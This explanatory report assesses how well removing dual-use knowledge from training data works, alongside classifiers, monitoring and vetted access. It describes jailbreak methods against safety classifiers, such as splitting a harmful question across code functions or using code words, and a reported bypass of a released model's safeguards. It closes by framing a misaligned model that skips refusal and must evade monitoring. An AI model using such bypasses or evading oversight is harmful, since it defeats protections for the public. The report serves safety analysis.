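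## What removal costs in useful ability

Removal adds safety only if developers use it, and few will use a method that makes a model noticeably worse for customers. How much useful ability a model loses depends on how cleanly the harmful knowledge separates from the useful knowledge around it. In the main experiments so far, the loss has mostly been small, but researchers chose subjects where the two separate fairly well and worked with models much smaller than commercial ones.

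### How to read a retain-forget curve

Researchers usually measure the damage to useful abilities with loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A low loss on medical papers means that the model has learned much of what they contain. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge therefore wants a high loss on the forget set (text containing that knowledge) and a low loss on the retain set (text containing what the model should still know). Most changes that raise the first loss also raise the second, a problem called the retain-forget trade-off.

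Graphs of the trade-off usually put retain loss along the bottom and forget loss up the side, so the best models are at the top left. An untrained model would be at the top right, since it predicts everything badly. A high forget loss by itself is therefore weak evidence of successful removal. A fair comparison looks at two methods with the same retain loss, and the one with the higher forget loss is better.

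The points on a curve can come from separate models, each trained after filtering out a different share of the text, such as 3%, 10% or 50%. They can also come from different moments in one training run. In that case, comparing two methods at the same retain loss may mean comparing one method's finished model with the other's half-trained one, and a method can have the better curve but still end training with a weaker model.

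Losses are hard to interpret, because going from 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 10 to 9. Researchers therefore convert them into computing power. Let *C* be the computing power used to train an unfiltered model, and *C*′ the smaller amount that would have given an unfiltered model the same loss as the filtered one. Then

compute penalty = 1 − *C*′/*C*, and compute slowdown = *C*/*C*′.

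A 95% penalty is the same as a 20-fold slowdown. Developers want the penalty to be large for the forget set and close to zero for everything else.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data, and tried six classifiers for finding it. The one that needed the least compute searched for a list of hazardous names. Another was a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples. The ones that needed the most compute used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and one of these gave it written rules about what to flag.

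The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they used Sonnet to write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU served as harmless documents, and its answers to WMDP questions served as harmful ones. Sonnet with written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole pretraining corpus.

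The rest of the procedure was simple:

1. The small classifier gave every document a score for harmfulness.
2. Chen and colleagues deleted the documents above a chosen threshold.
3. They drew replacements from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of documents.
4. They trained a model from scratch on each dataset and compared the two.

A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. At the threshold Anthropic selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reported. Performance on MMLU, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Results in mathematics were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly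 damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

Filtering removes little useful ability, but the safety improvement is also small. In 100 questions about hazardous topics, the filtered model would get about three fewer right. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and Anthropic gives its size only as "medium", so the result is poor evidence of how much useful ability a frontier model would lose if a developer removed its expert knowledge. The experiment also replaced the documents that the filter deleted. A developer who has already used all the good text available cannot do this, and would lose more useful ability than the experiment suggests.

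Unexpectedly, adding Sonnet as a second check on the small classifier's decisions made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Sonnet had written for the test. If so, a developer cannot choose a filter by its score on synthetic examples, and has to train models to find out how much useful ability each filter removes.

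### Gradient routing and text with the wrong label

A model learns as much from a document that a filter misses as from any other document. Gradient routing is meant to limit the effect of these missed documents. During training, a computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing*, a summary by the method's developers, describes multiplying these gradients by numbers that depend on the training text. A multiplier of zero for one part of the network stops the text from changing that part.

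In selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, text confidently labeled as being about the unwanted subject updates only a few reserved weights, which the developer later deletes, while text confidently labeled as being about other subjects updates only the rest of the model. Text without a confident label, which may include unwanted passages nobody has found, updates all the weights as usual. Those passages do limited damage because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have become good at predicting the subject, they also contribute much of the model's prediction on unlabeled passages about it, and so receive much of the correction. Shilov and colleagues checked for absorption by measuring gradients without any masking, and found that text on the unwanted subject produced the largest gradients in the reserved weights.

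Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish and measured how much remained. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabeled material had leaked. With a filter, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model trains on everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

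A more realistic experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled 3.7% of the text as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the compute penalties.

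| Subject tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry, although it deleted no articles with those labels. This is probably because biology articles help a model learn the neighbouring sciences, and no labeling method can avoid that loss. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but it reduced performance in medicine and chemistry much more than the weak filter did. An unfiltered model could have matched the masked model's performance in those subjects with 38% less computing power.

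The negative penalties come from the fixed training budget. The filtered models were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the removed biology, so they ended up better at history than the unfiltered model. The gap between selective gradient masking and the weak filter is therefore larger than masking's 5% penalty, because masking's general knowledge corresponds to 95% of the unfiltered model's computing power and the weak filter's to 110%.

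The additional forgetting also did little to make the model harder to retrain. The strictly filtered model and the one with masking both needed 350 steps to recover their knowledge of biology, and the weakly filtered one needed 325, compared with 50 for a model after ordinary unlearning. A developer with accurate labels would therefore do better to filter. Masking becomes attractive when much of the dangerous text is in documents that a classifier misses, which is probably normal on the open web.

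Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military topics and found a similar pattern. But their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so they could only measure how well the models predicted text.

### Deleting words and keeping the document

Both studies sorted whole documents, but a long, mostly harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, sorted individual tokens instead. One of the web pages they labeled is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove the medical phrase and keep the text about growing vegetables.

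Rathi and Radford removed medicine while trying to keep biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that small models could not show. Their method had four steps:

1. They labeled a sample of tokens with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, or if it adjoined a medical token and weakly activated one.
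2. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to medicine or to computers.
3. The classifier labeled the pretraining text.
4. They trained new models, either letting them read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replacing those tokens with a blank marker.

Researchers deleted between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-weight model at each setting. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

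The difference between the two kinds of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and both kinds slowed the learning of medicine more in the larger models. In the largest, deleting documents slowed learning about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. At 7,000-fold, an unfiltered training run with one seven-thousandth of the computing power would have predicted medical text as well. The 30-fold slowdown is close to the 20- to 25-fold slowdown implied by Shilov and colleagues' filters, which also deleted whole documents, although the subjects and models were different.

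On multiple-choice tests, the largest models with either kind of filtering scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no visible effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities, which is the best result so far for cleanly separating neighbouring fields.

The filter depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold and deleting more data, and large models can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. But the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

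### What the effect of model size shows

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both became larger. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for several dual-use subjects in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, while the gap on subjects that were not removed stayed small. These results count against the simplest version of the sceptics' forecast, in which larger filtered models catch up because they learn enough from the scraps left in their data to make filtering pointless.

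They are weaker evidence against the main version, in which a capable model works out or looks up what it was never taught. A model with 1.8 billion weights can do little of this, and loss on medical papers does not measure it. Part of the widening gap is also unsurprising, because a larger unfiltered model trains on more text, including more medical text, and so learns more medicine.

Rathi and Radford think the effect of filtering might grow with model size at first and then shrink once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter missed or from documents a user supplies. They would like to see experiments with models of more than 7 billion weights.

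There is also some evidence that missed passages matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, so they formed a smaller share of the training text. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need more accurate filters. But a poisoner chooses documents to teach one simple habit, whereas medicine consists of many facts, and a few missed passages cannot contain most of them. The concern is more serious for a dangerous capability that depends on a few key facts.

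Larger filtered models can fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but Rathi and Radford found that an attacker also needed a smaller fraction of the pretraining compute to restore their medical knowledge. Unlearned models became easier to restore even more quickly as they grew. At 1.8 billion weights, restoring the model trained with medical tokens blanked out took 13 times as much text as restoring an unlearned one, but restoring the model trained with whole documents deleted took only 1.5 times as much.

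### Why some subjects separate better than others

Specialist biology is relatively easy to remove without harming other abilities, because much of it consists of particular facts in a technical vocabulary that few other subjects use, which a filter can find. EleutherAI's filtered models lost most of their hazardous knowledge without notable damage to ordinary biology. The loss in neighbouring fields seems to depend on how much a developer wants to remove. Anthropic's filter did almost no damage to useful abilities when it removed a third of the model's small margin over random guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge, but stricter settings damaged chemistry and biology. This fits the company's later judgment that a filter strong enough to make a capable model unhelpful with weapons would remove too much ordinary science.

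Token filtering might reduce that loss, but medicine is easier to separate from biology than dangerous virology is from useful virology. Medical writing has its own vocabulary, while a paper on why a virus spreads may use the same words whether its reader is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Deleting fewer words at a time does not help if both readers need the same ones. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

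Offensive hacking has even less material of its own. The same code for copying data into memory may appear in a textbook, a faulty program, the patch that fixes it and the attack that exploits it. A filter can delete published exploits and hacking exercises, but ordinary programming also teaches a model to read a program closely and predict how it will fail, which is a skill customers want. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its later training, as one would expect if most of the skill is shared with ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity fairly cleanly, but they measured how well a model predicted research papers on the subject, which is closer to knowledge than to skill at breaking into a computer.

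Persuasion and planning are even harder to remove. Almost any editorial, sermon, sales letter or novel teaches something about changing people's minds, and almost any account of a project teaches something about planning one. If a developer deleted manuals on manipulation, a model would still learn much the same skills from the remaining text. Removing those skills successfully would make the model worse at teaching, negotiating and carrying out long tasks.

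Some broad capabilities can be removed as well as narrow ones. Spanish is a broad skill that applies to every subject people write about, yet Shilov and colleagues removed it from a small model with little difficulty. Spanish has its own words, so the training text for it was easy to identify and contributed little to the model's English. How easily an ability can be removed without harming others depends on how much it shares with them. Persuasion is a hard case because it shares nearly everything with ordinary communication.

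In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the research by Roland and colleagues, Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and calls this an open problem. Rathi and Radford identify a related weakness in their own approach. Their classifier looks for text about a subject, but a developer wants to delete the text that makes a model capable of doing harm. The two overlap, but some of the most influential passages may never mention the subject.

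### Defenders and researchers

Even a filter that removes only dangerous knowledge makes a model less useful, because some people need that knowledge for good reasons. Barez and colleagues give the example of security professionals, who rely on detailed information about vulnerabilities. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA also need to recognise dangerous sequences. A model without this knowledge can't help them with that work, while a well-funded attacker may be able to restore the knowledge.

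Honest users may also get wrong answers without realising it. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were irrelevant or repetitive, while others were mostly coherent but completely false. One coherent answer listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. A patient would probably notice that a repetitive answer is useless but might believe a coherent one. A larger model would probably give more answers that are coherent but false.

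Refusal training can reduce this danger, but how well it works depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents deleted refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones, which would make it less useful on every subject. Neither filtered model distinguished well between branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily train one to discuss neurology but decline questions about infectious disease.

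One reply to the objection is that defenders can supply the missing documents. EleutherAI's filtered models could answer questions about a paper when they had its abstract, and a security team can give a model the report on the flaw it needs to fix. This works well for someone who knows which document is relevant, but less well for a researcher who wants the model to suggest an idea from a paper they have never heard of, since that requires broad familiarity with the field. Unless the developer controls who can use the documents, an attacker can also supply them and get the same help, which makes removal less effective as a safeguard.

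Another reply is to make two versions of the model. O'Brien suggested earlier in 2026 that a developer could train one on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy further on the deleted text for registered scientists. He thought more than 99% of users might be satisfied with the filtered version, even if its knowledge stopped at around the first year of a doctorate. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal, and expect that a developer, who already has the text, could teach the deleted material to a filtered model reasonably efficiently, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

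Selective gradient masking could produce both a version for defenders and a version for everyone else in one training run, since the developer can keep a copy from before the reserved weights are deleted. In their first attempt, Shilov and colleagues found that this copy had an 85% compute penalty in biology even with all its weights, because biology text had changed so few of them during training. When they reserved more weights and let biology text change some of the shared ones, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants the defenders' version to be better at biology therefore has to leave more biology knowledge in the other version.

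Offering both a filtered model and an expert version that keeps the dangerous knowledge is most useful to a developer that keeps the weights private and can check who is asking for the expert version. An open-weight developer can publish only the filtered version, because publishing the expert one would give the knowledge to everyone. This leaves out defenders who chose open weights because they cannot send their data to another company, such as a hospital with patient records or a security team working on an undisclosed flaw. The developer could give them private copies of the expert version, but a single leaked copy would make filtering the public version pointless.

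## What removal adds when the developer keeps the weights

For a hosted model, the value of removal depends on how often attackers get past the other safeguards, and on whether those attackers would get past removal too.

### How well classifiers resist jailbreaks

Refusal training is usually an attacker's first obstacle, but its strength varies between models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model responded badly to harmful questions somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic adds classifiers, which it can retrain without changing the main model.

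Anthropic's earlier classifiers screened questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around them. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or ask for an answer in code words, such as "food flavourings" for chemicals. The newer classifiers check each answer together with the question while the model is still writing, which makes both tricks easier to spot.

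This takes more computing power, so Anthropic now screens in two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing power, relative to the earlier system | High-risk jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
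|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the cost of running a model. If the earlier system in the table added about as much, the newest one adds less than 1%.

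Testers made 198,000 attempts on the newest system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject, and they found none that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. One discovery is too few to measure a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 28 per million attempts, which is higher than the earlier system's measured rate. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

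The discovery rate also differs from an attacker's chance of success, because anyone who finds a jailbreak can reuse and share it. One discovery in 198,000 attempts could lead to many successful attacks if the developer is slow to notice.

Disguising a request to get past classifiers can make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get worse answers even when the developer hasn't removed any capabilities.

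### How Fable 5's classifiers failed

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This crudely imitates removal by giving the user a less capable model on the risky subject, but it works only if the classifier recognises the request.

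Anthropic reported that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to remain, and aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could catch attackers before they operated at scale.

Anthropic suspended the model within weeks. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and the US Commerce Department had responded with export controls. By early July, Anthropic had restored the model with a new classifier that reportedly blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method.

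The episode is evidence both for and against relying on classifiers. Anthropic could withdraw the model and repair its safeguards, but the bypass came soon after extensive testing had found no universal jailbreak. A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts at a known method may do much worse against a new one.

Anthropic and several partners then began work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria as the capability an attacker gains, the breadth of that gain, how easily an attacker can turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others can discover it. Removal should reduce the first two, because a jailbreak can unlock only what the model can do, but it would do little about the other two.

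Classifiers also get in the way of honest users. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead. A biologist could therefore lose access to the stronger model for much of a day's work. Broad filtering might do comparable damage to a model's knowledge of biology, and a developer who filtered out too much would have to train the model on it again. A developer can narrow a classifier later, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, which lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code and has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

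### Monitoring and vetted access

Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It normally deletes the data afterwards. The company's announcement contains no estimate of how many attackers this monitoring will catch, so any figure for its strength is largely a guess.

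OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access programme for security work, in February 2026. The programme began with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April, OpenAI opened it to thousands of verified professionals and hundreds of security teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Those with the highest levels of access could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

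Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes this as a dual-track approach, with a well-guarded version for the public and a more permissive one for defenders. OpenAI hoped this approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. It continued the approach in May with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

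Anthropic also offers two versions of one model. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry classifiers but with its hacking classifiers. By September, users could get fewer biology restrictions on Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and a similar programme for cybersecurity was due soon.

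Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so an unvetted user who gets past Fable's classifiers can get knowledge Anthropic reserves for vetted users of Mythos. If the public version lacked that knowledge, a jailbreak would be less useful. Removal would not help against a dishonest employee at a vetted laboratory or a thief using the laboratory's account, because the developer deliberately gave that account access to the knowledge, so monitoring is the main safeguard left in those cases.

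### A worked example of stacked safeguards

The value of removal depends on how many attempts the other safeguards already stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people seriously try to misuse a hosted model. The classifiers let 1% through, which leaves 10, and monitoring misses half of those, which leaves 5. If removal would stop 70% of attackers, it prevents 3.5 of the remaining attempts.

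In general,

attempts prevented = *N* × *c* × *m* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *c* the share that passes the classifiers, *m* the share of those that passes monitoring, and *r* the share of the remainder that removal stops. For an open-weight model, *c* and *m* are both 1, so the same removal method prevents 700 attempts. Its effect on each attacker is the same in both settings, but 995 of the hosted model's attackers have already failed.

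Removal still cuts the hosted model's remaining risk by 70%. Although 3.5 attempts out of 1,000 looks small, that reduction may matter a great deal if a single success could kill thousands of people.

The calculation so far assumes that attackers who get past the classifiers and monitoring are no better than others at working around the removal. They are probably more skilled, and many may know which scientific papers they need. Suppose that four of the five remaining attackers supply their own documents, and that this makes removal useless against them. Removal then has a 70% chance of stopping the fifth, so on average it prevents 0.7 of the five attempts, or 14%, even though it stops 70% of attackers overall.

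The correct value of *r* therefore comes from testing removal on people who have already got past the other safeguards. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results overstates the protection whenever the same skill or resources can defeat several of them.

Cunningham and colleagues observed a related effect in classifiers. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, as measured by how closely each pair's scores agreed on jailbreak attempts. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

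Removal can also make the classifiers more effective, because attackers who put hazardous papers in the prompt give them more to detect. If the classifiers catch two of the four attackers who do this, removal prevents 2.7 attempts in total, including the 0.7 from the attacker without documents. If attackers can disguise the papers well, the total stays close to 0.7.

Much of removal's value may come from periods when another safeguard has failed. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak, and the classifiers let through half of all attempts until the developer fixes them. Monitoring still misses half of those, so 250 attempts remain, and removal prevents 175 of them. *r* should also be closer to the original 70% during such a period, because less skilled attackers are getting through.

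| Invented case | Attempts left without removal | Attempts removal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards work and fail independently | 5 | 3.5 |
| Four of the last five attackers bring documents | 5 | 0.7 |
| The same, but classifiers catch two of those four | 5 | 2.7 |
| A published jailbreak gets half of all attempts past the classifiers | 250 | 175 |
| Open weights, with no classifiers or monitoring | 1,000 | 700 |

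If the classifiers are in this weakened state 5% of the time and otherwise work as in the first row, removal prevents an average of 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 175, or about 12 attempts per 1,000. Nearly three-quarters of that benefit comes from the periods when the classifiers are weak. Evaluating removal only when the other safeguards work would miss most of its value and leave out the risk of stolen weights.

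### The ceiling set by uplift

The worked example counts every attempt that gets through as a success for the attacker. A real attacker still has to do the laboratory work and might have managed it without the model, so removal can at most take away the model's uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift directly. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus.

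Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers cannot explain the small effect.

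Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three main tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

These figures give a rough estimate of the most that removal could achieve. If 1,000 novices had the internet group's success rate, about 66 would complete the main tasks without a model. With a model, 1.32 times as many would succeed, or about 87, so removing all the model's useful knowledge would prevent about 21 successes. The interval runs from 20 fewer successes with the model to 89 more. By the central estimate, perfect removal would prevent about 0.1 completed workflows among the five attackers left in the worked example.

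The small number of successes makes this ceiling uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it did not show that language models were useless to novices.

The trial also helps explain why knowledge in a model's weights may not have been the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because video shows better than text how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Removing biology from a model leaves those videos online. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so removal would have taken away less help.

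The ceiling may be higher now. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many biological tasks and can use tools that were not part of the trial. The participants' inexperience with AI also mattered. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

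Research on computer-based tasks has found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours with several models, and some of them outperformed experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the novices' accuracy at 4.16 times that of people with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people may gain more as they learn to use the models. If the 4.16 ratio applied to laboratory work, the ceiling in the calculation above would rise from 21 successes to about 208. That is a large assumption, because answering a question about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out.

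Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 also suggest greater uplift, mostly for people with training. The company treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but says it is difficult to be sure. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, teams of a PhD biologist and an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with general microbiologists did almost as well as those with plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Nobody in these exercises had to make the plans work in a laboratory.

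The more uplift a model provides, the more removal could achieve, but deleting specific facts may not remove uplift that comes from general reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although the company had not explicitly trained them for this.

### GRAM and removable modules

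For a well-guarded hosted model, removal may prevent few attacks in a normal month, so it is worth doing only if it costs little. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be very expensive. Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio worked with Anthropic to develop gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method meant to produce several versions of a model from one training run. Like selective gradient masking, GRAM controls which weights learn from which text, but it gives each subject its own removable part of the model.

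The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each dual-use subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, its general weights learn as usual. In some batches, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. When it trains on virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights stay frozen for some or all of these batches.
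4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, or keep it and switch it on for approved users.

In each of these layers, the calculation is

output = general part + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …,

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible configurations.

More thorough removal makes the expert version weaker, as it does with selective gradient masking. The developer controls this tradeoff by choosing how often to freeze the general weights. In their main test, Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from half of the dual-use batches.

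That test used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. The researchers trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects, sampling the subject text three or four times as often as usual. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the model's general performance stayed close to that of an unfiltered model. GRAM produced all five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each. Switching on all four modules at once did not make the model worse at virology.

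GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half of the labels, the GRAM model did as well on the removed subjects as the unfiltered model would have with 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM therefore still left a good deal of the unwanted knowledge in place, but less than filtering did.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. But they note in their online summary that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. This makes the trend less reassuring, because an attacker cares about how much help a model can give, not how far it trails a model that is unavailable. They also trained only one model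 per method at each of the two largest sizes.

To test whether removal would last, the researchers retrained the models on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. The attack was small compared with EleutherAI's attack on filtered models, which used about 600 times as much text. A small attack is a more realistic test for hosted models than for models with released weights, because users can retrain a hosted model only through a service that the developer controls and can limit.

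Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it on a frontier model. Roland and colleagues tested only how well their models predicted text, and they do not know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. GRAM would also complicate a developer's training system, and, like filtering, it has difficulty with dangerous skills that are entangled with useful ones.

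A question posted about the research, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises another possible limit. A model that keeps learning after release could recover a missing subject from its users' documents, even if nobody set out to retrain it. The developer of a hosted model could prevent some of this by controlling which conversations change the weights, but would again need classifiers to recognise dangerous conversations.

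If GRAM works in large models, a developer could use it to make classifiers less restrictive. With the virology module off, Anthropic might not need to send most biology questions to a weaker model, and it could turn the module on for approved laboratories. Honest users would get better answers, but risk would fall less than if the classifiers stayed as strict as before. The modules would still be on the developer's servers, so anyone who stole all the weights would get the dangerous knowledge too.

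## What removal adds against a misaligned model

A person who wants to misuse a hosted model has to get past its refusals and classifiers. A misaligned model running inside its developer's systems needs no jailbreak, because refusing is its own behaviour and it may simply not refuse. It may also work for days with tools and save notes that it or other models can use later. A simple formula helps to compare the safeguards that remain:

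expected harm = *p*(it tries) × *p*(it succeeds if it tries) × *p*(nobody stops it) × damage.

Alignment training should lower the first probability, capability removal the second, and monitoring the third. Containment makes success harder and limits the damage. Removal does not depend on the model's aims, but the factors affect one another, so removal could make some of them worse.

### Knowledge a misaligned model could use

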